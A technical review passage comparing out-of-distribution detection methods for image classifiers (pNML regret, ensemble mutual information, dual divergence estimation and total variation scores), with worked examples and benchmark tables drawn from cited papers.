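How well the training set covers a new input depends on the loss. In the squared-error formula, every training image adds the same kind of term to XᵀX, however confidently the network classifies it. Under cross-entropy with two classes, an image with predicted probability p constrains small changes to the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A network that is nearly certain about all its training images would therefore adjust to fit a new example much more easily than the squared-error formula implies, and the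 exact regret could be much higher.

The effect of this difference on detection depends on how it changes the ranking of inputs. If cross-entropy scaled up t by the same factor for every input, the order would hardly change. It would change more if the images that cover some directions were much harder to classify than others. Bibas and colleagues defend the squared-error objective by showing that it is equivalent to minimising log loss over a certain family of normal distributions. The closed form is therefore a legitimate pNML for that family, but the network they apply it to belongs to a different family.

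### The 74 benchmark pairings

Bibas and colleagues tested the regret on 74 pairings of a trained network with a set of outliers. The image networks were DenseNet-100, ResNet-34 and WideResNet-40 models, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN or ImageNet-30 (30 classes from ImageNet).

The existing methods they discuss include the largest softmax probability, ODIN, energy fine-tuning, the Gram method and outlier exposure with confidence control (OECC). The Gram method compares correlations between an input's features in intermediate layers with those of training images from the predicted class. OECC is a variant of Outlier Exposure.

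The pNML code computes the regret on top of an existing method. This shows what the regret adds to that method's network, but if the method needs outliers for tuning or training, so does the combination. The claim that pNML needs no extra data therefore holds only when it runs on an ordinary classifier.

Bibas and colleagues report in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that their approach outperformed leading methods in nearly all 74 pairings. The abstract gives the largest improvement as 15.6%, while the introduction gives it as 15.2%. The consistency of the improvement across pairings is more informative than either figure, since the largest of 74 improvements is a poor guide to the typical one. The results don't show how much of the gain comes from the regret formula and how much from rescaling the features, which could improve other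 scores too.

### Results in an independent comparison

In November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier systematically compared 22 scores, including pNML. For each setting, they used statistical tests on the rankings to find a "top group" of scores that they could not distinguish from the best one. They measured success with AUGRC, which reflects how often a detector accepts inputs it should reject, over all thresholds. Lower values are better.

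pNML's ranking depended on the network. On vision transformers that were pretrained and then fine-tuned, pNML was in the top groups of scores for both near and far outliers. For far outliers, it was one of three scores that stood out, and the other two measure how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions of the training features. This fits the view that much of pNML's ability to detect outliers comes from t. On VGG-13, an older image network trained from scratch, pNML was not among the leading scores, which included energy and several measures of feature geometry.

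The failure to lead on VGG-13 is weaker evidence than the success on transformers. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier corrected their tests for the large number of comparisons, the top groups kept all their scores and gained others, so a score's exclusion from a top group may be due to chance.

They also filtered the features before computing the class probabilities, keeping only the main directions of variation. Their definition of the filtered score leaves t unchanged, so the experiment shows how sensitive the regret is to the probabilities alone. On VGG-13, keeping the main directions of the predicted class improved pNML in 40 of 48 comparisons and brought it into two more top groups. Keeping the main directions of the whole training set made it worse in 38 of 40.

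## Mutual information between members of an ensemble

pNML measures how far one new example could shift a classifier's prediction. An ensemble takes a more direct route, in which developers train several classifiers on the same garments and check whether they disagree about a new picture. In a deep ensemble, the members share an architecture and a training set, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights instead, and each set of weights drawn from it acts as a member. Leaving dropout on at inference is a cheap approximation, because each random pattern of switched-off units gives a slightly different network.

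### Splitting the entropy of the average prediction

Let p_m be the class probabilities that member m gives for an input, and let p̄ be their average over all M members. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ D(p_m‖p̄)

The left side is the total entropy. On the right, the average entropy of the members measures how uncertain their individual predictions are, and the average divergence measures how much those predictions differ. The equation holds because each divergence equals −H(p_m) − Σ p_m(y) ln p̄(y), and averaging the second term over the members gives H(p̄).

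Suppose we pick a member at random and draw a label from its prediction. The average divergence is also the mutual information between the member and the label, which measures how much knowing the member reduces uncertainty about the label. A detector can calculate it directly from the class probabilities, without training another network to estimate it. Researchers often call the average entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from the data, and the mutual information "epistemic" uncertainty, which more data could remove.

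The table shows the split, in nats, for two members and two classes.

| Predictions of the two members | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

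Two members that favour opposite classes have the same total entropy as two that each split their probability evenly between those classes. The main attraction of mutual information is that it distinguishes these cases. In an ensemble trained on images of clothing, every member should split its probability for a garment halfway between a shirt and a coat, while different members might favour different classes for a digit.

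Mutual information is zero whenever the members agree, including when they are all confidently wrong. If every member labels a handwritten 1 as trousers with probability 0.99, the detector accepts the image as in-distribution.

When the members' predictions are uncertain, they also can't disagree much, because the total entropy is at most ln K for K classes and the mutual information is therefore at most ln K minus the average entropy. Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) for a garment, and (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) for a digit. Total entropy ranks the digit as more anomalous, but mutual information ranks the garment as more anomalous, even though the members favor different classes only for the digit.

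### What training does to disagreement

Developers normally train each ensemble member separately by cross-entropy. No member has access to the others' predictions, so training never computes the mutual information or includes it in the loss.

Cross-entropy discourages disagreement between members on the training garments. If two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.20 nats. If both gave it 0.5, the average prediction would be the same, but the loss would be only 0.69 nats. Training therefore tends to keep the score low on ID inputs, but no term in the loss rewards disagreement on digits.

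*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that epistemic uncertainty in a deep ensemble arises only from randomness in the training procedure. Whether members trained on garments disagree about a digit depends on whether different starting weights happen to produce different predictions for it. Some methods train for diversity. For example, *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) encourages members to base their predictions on different regions of the image, and compares this with three methods that mainly optimise the diversity of the members' predictions. But a diversity term computed only on garments does not determine whether the members will disagree about digits.

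### The ImageNet experiment of Xia and Bouganis

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested whether disagreement explains why ensembles detect outliers better than single networks. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, and used nine outlier sets, including similar ImageNet classes (Near-ImageNet-200), wildlife photographs (iNaturalist), textures, medical images and noise. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC, with single-network results averaged over the five members.

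| Score | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist | Average of nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, largest probability | 82.2%, 0.776 | 60.8%, 0.884 | 66.6%, 0.845 |
| Single network, entropy | 82.3%, 0.782 | 59.2%, 0.896 | 62.1%, 0.860 |
| Single network, energy | 82.6%, 0.760 | 46.2%, 0.908 | 47.7%, 0.886 |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 80.9%, 0.797 | 57.2%, 0.911 | 58.0%, 0.882 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 80.4%, 0.798 | 52.3%, 0.917 | 57.5%, 0.881 |
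| Ensemble, mutual information | 84.2%, 0.779 | 90.1%, 0.820 | 78.8%, 0.835 |
| Ensemble, average energy | 80.5%, 0.776 | 40.1%, 0.924 | 43.4%, 0.902 |

On average, mutual information did worse than the largest softmax probability of a single network. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 was about 31 percentage points higher than with a single network's entropy. The ensemble was still useful, since its total entropy and average entropy both did better than the entropy of a single network.

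Total and average entropy performed almost equally well overall, so including disagreement in the score made little difference, though it helped on textures and hurt on iNaturalist. Xia and Bouganis found that mutual information varied much less between images than average entropy did, so average entropy largely determined the total. Among images with the same average entropy, mutual information was similar for ID and OOD images, except that it was slightly higher for textures.

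They attribute the poor results to most outliers making the individual networks unsure, which limited how much they could disagree. (One sentence in the paper states that average entropy is much lower on OOD data, but the explanation and the AUROCs both imply that it is higher.) Mutual information fails in these cases because it subtracts the average entropy, the part of the total entropy that separates the outliers from the ID images.

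The exception was ImageNet-O, the set of confidently misclassified photographs, where mutual information performed best. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the individual members were more confident on these images and could therefore disagree more.

Another possible explanation for why ensembles help is that each member's entropy makes different errors as a detector, and averaging cancels some of them. Suppose both members give a garment an entropy of 0.3, while one digit gets 0.2 and 0.6 and another gets 0.6 and 0.2. Each member ranks one digit below the garment, but both digits average 0.4, so the average correctly ranks both above it. Diversity between members improves the detector here, even though the average entropy doesn't measure that diversity.

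Xia and Bouganis support this with Jensen's inequality. If a linear rule converts each member's score into a probability that the input is OOD, the log loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the members' average log loss. This does not guarantee a better AUROC or an improvement over the best member.

The explanation implies that averaging should also improve better scores, and averaging energy across the ensemble reduced FPR95 from 47.7% to 43.4%. But a single network's energy had a lower average FPR95 than either of the ensemble's entropy scores, with about a fifth of the computation. On Near-ImageNet-200, however, the ensemble's entropy scores had a higher AUROC than its average energy.

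The experiment used only one architecture and one training set, and Xia and Bouganis limit their claim to convolutional networks at the scale of ImageNet.

### Experiments that favour mutual information

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compares three measures of disagreement between ensemble members, each derived from a different loss, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The log loss gives mutual information. The squared-error loss gives the average squared difference between the members' probabilities and the mean prediction. The zero-one loss gives a measure that depends on whether members favour a different class from the ensemble, so it is zero if they all favour the same class, however much their confidence differs.

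For an ensemble of five networks with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the AUROCs were 0.860 for mutual information, 0.852 for the squared-error version and 0.762 for the zero-one version. Mutual information also had the highest AUROC on scene photographs and house numbers, and when dropout or an approximate Bayesian method replaced the ensemble. This shows that mutual information is a good measure of disagreement, but the comparison leaves out total and average entropy, so it doesn't contradict Xia and Bouganis. Hofman and colleagues caution that the advantage of mutual information may depend on the type of shift.

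*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compares mutual information with a confidence score, the largest softmax probability. An ensemble of five networks was trained on the records of intensive-care patients and tested on detecting the records of newborns. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.701 for the largest softmax probability. This result comes from a single trained ensemble.

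*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) challenges this more directly. It scored CIFAR-10 outliers with models trained on CIFAR-100 and found mutual information more informative than total entropy. It also reports that the average mutual information was 3.4 times as high on outliers as on ID images for its own type of ensemble, and 3.2 times as high for a deep ensemble. Such ratios are weak evidence of good detection, because in the hospital experiment the variance of the predictions had a higher ratio than mutual information (2.72 against 2.32) but a slightly lower AUROC.

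The choice of network can reverse the result even when the outliers stay the same. Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, trained two networks to label every pixel of a street scene and tested how well several scores could tell auto-rickshaws, a class missing from the training data, from cars. Mutual information, computed with dropout, was among the worst scores on PSPNet but had the best AUROC on DeeplabV3+, where it beat even ODIN, which they had tuned on OOD images. However, adding the dropout layers reduced the overlap between DeeplabV3+'s predicted and true regions from 0.793 to 0.725.

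### Excess loss and the likelihood ratio

In July 2026, Paplhám and colleagues argued that OOD detection is the wrong test of epistemic uncertainty, because the two tasks call for different scores. If the true class probabilities for an input are p* and the ensemble predicts p̄, the ensemble's expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by D(p*‖p̄). They call this excess the regret, but pNML's regret compares a prediction with refitted models instead of the true probabilities.

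Since p* is unknown, a Bayesian learner treats each member's prediction as a possible value of p* and averages D(p_m‖p̄) over the members. This average is the mutual information, which therefore estimates how much better the classifier could predict the label. In the example with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the excess loss is 0.368 nats whichever member is right.

The likelihood ratio, the best score for detecting outliers, does not use labels. An unusual garment can have a high excess loss and still be in-distribution. A digit, as in pNML, has no correct label to measure the loss against.

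Paplhám and colleagues' comparison of fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 photographs illustrates the difference. The deep ensemble, scored by its epistemic uncertainty, ranked first at detecting near outliers and second at far ones, but eighth at ordering ID images by their excess loss. Evidential networks, which output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass, ranked first on excess loss but fifth and sixth on outliers. Random variation is unlikely to explain these differences, because the excess-loss rankings from different training runs had an average correlation of 0.93.

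The ensemble placed eighth on a measure of how well each method orders its own predictions, regardless of their quality. But it ranked third on the excess loss that remained after rejecting uncertain images, averaged over all rejection rates. The rankings for excess loss and outlier detection also agreed better on another dataset, photographs of faces labelled with apparent ages, where they correlated at 0.64 for near outliers and 0.47 for far ones.

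Li and colleagues tested the related claim that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the training set grows. They trained a Bayesian last layer on fixed ImageNet features to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, the distribution over weights narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single network.

### What defenders of mutual information can answer

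A score can rank inputs well without estimating the likelihood ratio. The argument from excess loss shows that good outlier detection doesn't prove an uncertainty estimate is accurate, but it doesn't show that mutual information detects outliers badly. The deep ensemble's first and second places suggest that mutual information can detect them well. Those rankings compare different methods, though, so they don't show whether the same ensemble would have done better with total entropy.

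The claim that disagreement vanishes with more data assumes that the data eventually determine all the weights that matter. This is reasonable for Li and colleagues' single layer on fixed features, but less so for a whole network. Suppose the pixels in one corner are zero in every garment picture, and each pixel has its own weights in the first layer. The weights for that corner then have no effect on the training loss, so they keep their random starting values unless regularisation shrinks them. If a digit has ink in that corner, each member multiplies those pixels by different random weights, so the members could still disagree however many garments the training set contained, although this is not guaranteed. Convolutional networks apply the same weights across the whole image, which makes this case less likely.

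Another argument for mutual information is that total entropy can be high for ambiguous ID inputs as well as for outliers. Li and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, and found an AUROC of only about 0.6 for separating them from outliers. Mutual information should handle such photographs better if the members all spread their probability over the same plausible labels. But Xia and Bouganis found that it also overlooks outliers for which every member's prediction is uncertain.

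Outside outlier detection, developers can use mutual information to choose which pictures to label next, because it equals the information that a picture's label is expected to provide about the model's weights. Paplhám and colleagues confirm that it is the optimal score for choosing one picture to label when the goal is to learn as much as possible about the weights. However, the picture whose label is most informative about the weights may not be the one that most improves accuracy.

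## Dual divergence estimation fitted to the test set

The members of an ensemble output probabilities, so a detector can calculate their mutual information exactly. Comparing a batch of new pictures with the training data is harder, because the definition of KL divergence requires both densities and the detector has only samples. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, which the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan published in 1975, replaces the densities with a search over functions:

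D(p‖q) = max over f of { E_p[f(x)] − ln E_q[exp f(x)] }

The function f assigns a number to every input. The first term is an average over p and the second is the logarithm of an average over q, so samples are enough to approximate both.

### The log density ratio as the best function

In the earlier toy example, 90% of garment pictures are of kind A, 5% are of kind B and 5% are of kind C. For digit pictures, the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%. The table gives the formula's values in nats, with digits as p and garments as q.

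| f for A, B, C | First term | Second term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2 | 1.40 | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 7.00 | 7.01 | −0.01 |
| −2.20, 1.39, 2.64 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 2.80, 6.39, 7.64 | 6.90 | 5.00 | 1.90 |

Raising f for kind C increases the first term, but the exponential in the second term penalises a very high value because some garments are also of kind C. The third row uses the log density ratio, ln(p/q), and gives the true divergence of 1.90 nats. The fourth row adds 5 to every value, which raises both terms equally and leaves their difference unchanged. The best function is therefore the log density ratio plus any constant.

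McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a short proof that the difference between the two terms can't exceed D(p‖q). Any f defines a distribution r proportional to q(x) exp f(x), and the difference equals D(p‖q) − D(p‖r). The bound holds because D(p‖r) is never negative, and it is reached only when r = p.

A real test set may mix digits with garments. If a share π of the test inputs is OOD, the density ratio between test and ID inputs is

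1 − π + π r(x)

where r(x) is now the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x). This always increases with r(x), so the best function ranks inputs exactly as the Neyman–Pearson lemma requires, for the outliers actually present and without any labels. With π = 0.5, the log ratios for A, B and C are −0.59, 0.92 and 2.01, in the same order as before.

Detectors of this type are older than neural versions of the formula. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2008), in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, estimated the density ratio without estimating either density. Scott and Blanchard, in *Novelty Detection*, showed that detectors built using an unlabelled sample containing some outliers can be statistically consistent whatever the distribution of the outliers, which is impossible for a fixed detector.

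### Neural estimation of mutual information

*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network as f and trained it by gradient ascent on the formula. Mutual information is a KL divergence, so the formula applies to it directly. For pictures and labels, the first term uses real picture–label pairs and the second uses pictures with shuffled labels. *MINERVA* (2025) builds on the method to select informative input features.

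Training can be unstable. Choi and Lee (2020), in *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization*, found that the network's outputs kept drifting after the estimate had settled, because adding a constant to every output doesn't change the estimate. The estimate diverged when they used batches of 32 instead of 100. They stabilised training by adding a penalty that keeps the formula's second term near a chosen value.

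### A network fitted to each test set

Garg, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *In- or Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dual Divergence Estimation*, turned the estimator into a detector. It has N known ID images and M unlabelled test images, and works in three steps:

1. Run all the images through a trained classifier and keep the features from its top hidden layer.
2. Train a small separate network f on these features to maximise (1/M) Σ f(x_j) − ln[(1/N) Σ exp f(x_i)], where x_j are test images and x_i are ID images.
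3. Flag every test image whose value of f is higher than that of any known ID image.

Each test image contributes f(x_j)/M to the estimated divergence, so the detector scores exactly what its loss optimises. Fitting and scoring also use the same computation on the same images, but this consistency comes from training the detector on the test inputs it scores.

Garg and colleagues fit new weights for every test set, which takes seconds for a few thousand images. They recommend large batches (10,000 in their experiments) and a few hundred updates.

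### Why long fitting flags ID inputs

If the test set contains only garments, the true divergence is zero and the best function f is constant. But the network is fitted to samples, and no test picture is identical to a training picture. A flexible enough network can therefore output c for every test garment and 0 for every training garment. The estimated divergence is then c, which can grow without limit, so the sample version of the formula has no maximum.

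The detector works because networks usually learn shared differences before they memorise individual images. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) observed this in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* when they fine-tuned a classifier to predict the same artificial class label for every unlabelled image. With the house-number digits 0–4 as the known classes and 5–9 as outliers, the classifier learned the artificial label for the outliers first and for the ID images much later. Their method stops training when accuracy on held-out ID images begins to fall.

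Garg and colleagues found the same pattern. Their detector flagged almost no ID test images during the first few hundred updates, then more and more as fitting continued. To set the operating point for FPR95, they keep fitting the network until it flags about 5% of ID test images, rather than lowering the threshold, which sets this point in other detectors.

### The guarantee above log N

Garg and colleagues also propose a stricter threshold, the smooth maximum of the known ID values:

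s = ln Σ exp f(x_i)

It lies between the largest value and the largest value plus ln N. Let A be the set of test inputs with f above s. For the fitted f, the estimated divergence of A from the ID images is

average of f over A − ln[(1/N) Σ exp f(x_i)] = average of f over A − s + ln N

This is greater than ln N because every value in A is greater than s. Refitting f to A alone can only raise the estimate.

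For example, if four known garments have values 0, 1, 1 and 2, then s is 2.63 and ln N is 1.39. A test picture with value 3 has an estimated divergence of 3 − 2.63 + 1.39 = 1.76 nats. A picture with value 2.3 would exceed the ordinary maximum of 2 but not the smooth maximum of 2.63.

The derivation uses only one property of f, that A lies above the threshold, so the result also holds for an untrained or overfitted network. A test garment that the network has memorised can satisfy it too. The theorem does not limit false alarms or missed outliers, and it does not cover future inputs, which were not used in the estimate.

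Garg and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that more ID data improves detection. This may well be true, but the theorem is weak evidence for it because adding ID images also raises s and makes the test stricter. Their default detector uses the ordinary maximum, for which the same calculation guarantees only that the estimated divergence is positive.

### Limits on estimating large divergences

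An estimate above ln N also can't serve as a reliable lower bound on the true divergence. Suppose each picture from the clothing source has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a digit. The divergence of digits from this source is then at most ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Yet a sample of 10,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing no digits, and would then look like a sample from a source that never produces them. Such a sample is therefore not enough to conclude with high confidence that the divergence exceeds 9.2 nats.

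McAllester and Stratos use this argument to prove that no high-confidence lower bound valid for all distributions can exceed ln N, even if p is known exactly and only q is sampled. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for two sets of N samples, which is closer to the detector's situation. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that a modest number of samples is enough.

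The estimates are noisy as well. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with the best possible f, the variance of the estimate for a large sample of size n is at least about

(exp D − 1)/n

where D is the true divergence. At 10 nats and a batch of 10,000, the variance is at least 2.2, which means a standard deviation of about 1.5 nats. In McAllester and Stratos's experiment, with batches of 128 and a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, the Donsker–Varadhan estimate was 62.0 nats even after they had tuned the settings to bring it as close to the truth as possible.

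More favourable results require assumptions about the distributions. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) proves that the neural estimator converges under suitable conditions and bounds its error. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) gives an explicit bound for sufficiently regular distributions with bounded support, with a sampling error proportional to 1/√n. Such bounds can't apply to garments and digits if their distributions don't overlap, because the true divergence is then infinite.

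These limits matter less for the detector than for the theorem, because the detector only has to rank inputs correctly. In Choi and Lee's unstable runs, the network separated the two kinds of sample before its outputs exploded. Replacing KL divergence with total variation, which never exceeds 1, avoids having to estimate very large values.

### The ImageNet experiment

Garg and colleagues tested the detector on features from a WideResNet-101, a large image network trained on ImageNet. Their 51 outlier sets included scene photographs, chest X-rays, handwriting, playing cards and QR codes. The table gives FPR95 averaged over all 51 sets and over the four that earlier studies used: SUN and Places (scenes), iNaturalist (wildlife) and Textures.

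| Method | All 51 sets | Four established sets |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 32% | 64.0% |
| Energy | 25% | 66.5% |
| ReAct | 18% | 37.0% |
| ASH | 20% | 20.0% |
| Divergence, ordinary maximum | 4% | 13.5% |
| Divergence, smooth maximum | 8% | 25.0% |
| Divergence, ID images mixed into test sets | 10% | 27.5% |
| Divergence, fitted beforehand on validation outliers | 12% | 44.0% |
| Divergence, only 100 known ID images | 31% | 47.3% |

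ReAct was the best existing method over all 51 sets. The comparison slightly favours it, because its threshold accepted only 87% of ID test images, compared with 95% for the divergence detector. But many of the sets are easy, and ReAct had an FPR95 of 0% on seven of them, including captchas and brand logos. On the four established sets, ASH was much better than ReAct, and it beat the divergence detector on textures, with an FPR95 of 12% against 15%.

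In the main experiment, every test set contained only outliers. The ID test images apparently had their own network, since the weights are specific to each test set and the researchers report a single ID acceptance rate for all 51 test sets. The detector therefore never had to separate garments from digits in the same test set. The permutation test under batch normalisation has the same problem.

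Mixing 3,000 ID test images into each set addresses this problem and raises mean FPR95 from 4% to 10%. FPR95 rises from 18% to 37% on SUN, and from 5% to 38% on a set of YouTube thumbnails. This is probably because mixing leaves the network a much weaker difference to learn. In the toy example, reducing the share of digits from 100% to 5% lowers the log density ratio for kind C from 2.64 to 0.50, although the order is unchanged. On the four established sets, the mixed version does worse than ASH, but it accepted 98% or 99% of ID images in those sets, compared with 93% for ASH. The gap would be smaller at equal acceptance rates.

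Mean FPR95 also rose as the number of known ID images fell, from 9% with 30,000 images to 14% with 10,000, 15% with 1,000 and 31% with 100. With 100 images, the results for a single outlier set often varied by 30 percentage points or more between random selections.

The detector performed worse with a vision transformer, ViT-L-16. Its FPR95 averaged about 33% over the 51 sets and was 91% on SUN and 96% on Places. Most existing methods accepted nearly all outliers in this experiment.

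### The advantage of training on test inputs

A confidence score is computed from each picture alone, whereas Garg and colleagues fit the divergence detector to the same outliers they then test it on. The two approaches solve different problems, and none of the 14 existing methods in the comparison was fitted to the test inputs. Access to the test set might therefore explain the whole drop from 18% to 4%, so the drop can't show whether the Donsker–Varadhan formula is a good choice.

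The version fitted beforehand gives a fairer comparison. Garg and colleagues trained one network to separate ImageNet images from artificially altered copies, then applied it unchanged to all 51 sets. Like a discriminator trained on auxiliary outliers, it can score images one at a time. Its mean FPR95 of 12% is still better than ReAct's, but it accepted 82% of texture images as in-distribution and did worse than ReAct and ASH on the four established sets. Fine-tuning it on each test set, with 20% of the usual computation, reduced the mean across all 51 sets to 7%.

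They also tried smaller batches by dividing each test set into 100 parts, with a median size of 28 images, and adding 300 ID images and 300 altered images to each part. Mean FPR95 was 5%, so the detector doesn't need thousands of test images at once. However, every part still contained outliers from a single source.

An ordinary classifier trained to separate known ID images from test images would be the natural control, because its optimal output ranks inputs by the same density ratio. Țifrea and colleagues trained such a classifier, with early stopping, using unlabelled sets that were half ID and half OOD. They measured AUROC on fresh images from the same mixture, so memorising the unlabelled images could not improve the result. The table compares this classifier with an ordinary ensemble, which ignores the unlabelled set, and with their own ensemble, whose members learn different artificial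 labels for that set.

| ID and OOD classes | Ordinary ensemble | Classifier, known against unlabelled | Ensemble with artificial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, two halves | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, two halves | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The classifier reached 1.00 on far outliers, such as house numbers for a CIFAR-10 model. On near outliers, access to unlabelled test data did not guarantee an improvement, and how the detector used the data mattered more. None of Garg and colleagues' 51 sets consists of held-out ImageNet classes, so their experiment provides little evidence about near outliers, which are harder to detect.

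Training on test inputs is reasonable when the whole collection is available before decisions are needed. Țifrea and colleagues give the example of a hospital that searches each week's X-rays for a new disease. Garg and colleagues use their estimator in reverse, selecting past heart recordings and stock prices that resemble current data and adding them to a forecasting model's training set. A robot that must react to each camera image as it arrives can't use the method in this form.

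### Controlling false alarms after fitting

Even when the whole test set is available, the detector needs a valid threshold. Fitting lowers f for the known garments and raises it for all test pictures, including those of garments. A test garment may therefore exceed the threshold simply because it was in the test set.

Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, solve this problem by hiding some known ID inputs in the test set. They train a classifier to separate the remaining known inputs from this mixture. During training, the hidden garments and the test garments receive identical treatment, so their scores are comparable. If ℓ is the number of hidden inputs, each test input gets the p-value

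p = (1 + number of hidden inputs with a higher score) / (ℓ + 1)

If four of the 99 hidden garments score higher than a test picture, the picture has a p-value of 0.05. A standard statistical procedure then flags pictures while keeping the expected share of ID inputs among them below a chosen level α, even if the classifier is poor. Marandon and colleagues also prove that any score that increases with the density ratio gives the best possible detection rate under this control.

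For the procedure to flag at least k of m test inputs, the number of hidden inputs, ℓ, should exceed m/(αk). With 1,000 test pictures and α = 0.05, about 200 hidden garments are enough if there are 100 pictures to flag, but finding a single outlier takes about 20,000.

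## Total variation as both loss and score

Total variation distance compares two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, so it avoids the very large values that make KL divergence hard to estimate. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event:

TV(p,q) = max over events A of [p(A) − q(A)] = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

In the toy example with three kinds of pictures, the event that best separates digits from garments is "kind B or C". It covers 90% of digits and 10% of garments, so the total variation (TV) is 0.8. A detector that flags kinds B and C misses 10% of digits and wrongly flags 10% of garments. These error rates add up to 0.2, which equals 1 − TV, the lowest sum any detector can achieve (Ghazi and Issa, 2023, *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*).

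As with the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a search over functions gives the same quantity, but here the functions are bounded:

TV(p,q) = max over |T| ≤ ½ of { E_p[T(x)] − E_q[T(x)] }

*f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), a paper on training image generators, lists the best function for many divergences. For total variation, it is ½ wherever p is larger than q and −½ wherever q is larger. Kinds B and C therefore both get ½, although their density ratios are 4 and 14, while the log density ratio gives them different scores. A 5% limit on false alarms requires flagging kind C alone, which no threshold on the two-valued function can do. Using this function instead of the log density ratio lowers AUROC only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.90.

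### An extra label for outliers

In January 2026, Ma and colleagues introduced TV-OOD, which uses total variation in both the training loss and the score. They attach an extra layer to a trained classifier with K classes. For an image x and any label y, this layer outputs a number T(x,y) between −½ and ½.

The training data mix ID images with outliers. ID images keep their class labels, and every outlier gets the label K+1. The network estimates the total variation between the distribution of real image–label pairs and the distribution of images with shuffled labels. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the same two distributions.

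Let m be the share of ID images in the mixture and m_j the share of class j among them. Training maximises the average over all images of

Sc(x,y) = T(x,y) − m Σ_j m_j T(x,j) − (1 − m) T(x,K+1)

where y is the image's label. The last two terms subtract the average of T over shuffled labels, so Sc measures how much better the image fits the label y than a random one. At inference, the classifier predicts one of the K ordinary classes, and the detector computes Sc for that class. Here a higher score means "more ordinary", the opposite of the convention used so far. The detector scores each image separately, but it needs outliers in training.

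Ma and colleagues introduce the extra label partly in response to Xia and Bouganis's ensemble experiment, objecting that mutual information is not defined for OOD images. An ensemble's mutual information is defined for any image, so the objection does not apply to it. The objection is more relevant to a network T trained only on garments and their labels, since that training would not determine T for a digit.

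### The scores of an ideal network

For a given image, the expected contribution to the objective is

Σ_y [p(y|x) − p(y)] T(x,y)

where the sum covers all K+1 labels and p(y) is the share of training images with label y. The best T is therefore ½ for labels that are more likely for this image than in the mixture as a whole, and −½ for labels that are less likely.

Suppose m is 0.5, the value used in all the TV-OOD experiments, and there are 100 equally common classes. Each class then makes up 0.5% of the mixture, and outliers make up 50%. The table shows the ideal values for an image that clearly belongs to a class and for a clear outlier.

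| | ID image | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| T at the predicted class | ½ | −½ |
| T at the other 99 classes | −½ | −½ |
| T at label K+1 | −½ | ½ |
| Average T over shuffled labels | −0.495 | 0 |
| Sc in training, at the true label | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Sc at inference, at the predicted class | 0.995 | −0.5 |

An ID image that could equally belong to two classes scores 0.99, so this kind of ambiguity barely lowers the score. If the score were the largest softmax probability, the ambiguity would halve it.

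However, the ideal score takes only three values for an image that resembles a single class: 0.995 if the probability of being ID is above 0.5, 0.495 if it is between 0.005 and 0.5, and −0.5 if it is below 0.005. So images with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

In practice, a network's outputs lie between the two extremes. Nowozin and colleagues recommend ½ tanh(v) as the output function, which approaches ±½ without reaching either. The ideal solution does not determine how images rank within a level, so their ranking depends on how close training has brought each output to ±½. This ranking affects FPR95 because in the ideal case nearly all ID images are at the top level, and no threshold separates the lowest 5% of them from the rest.

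### True labels in training, predicted labels at inference

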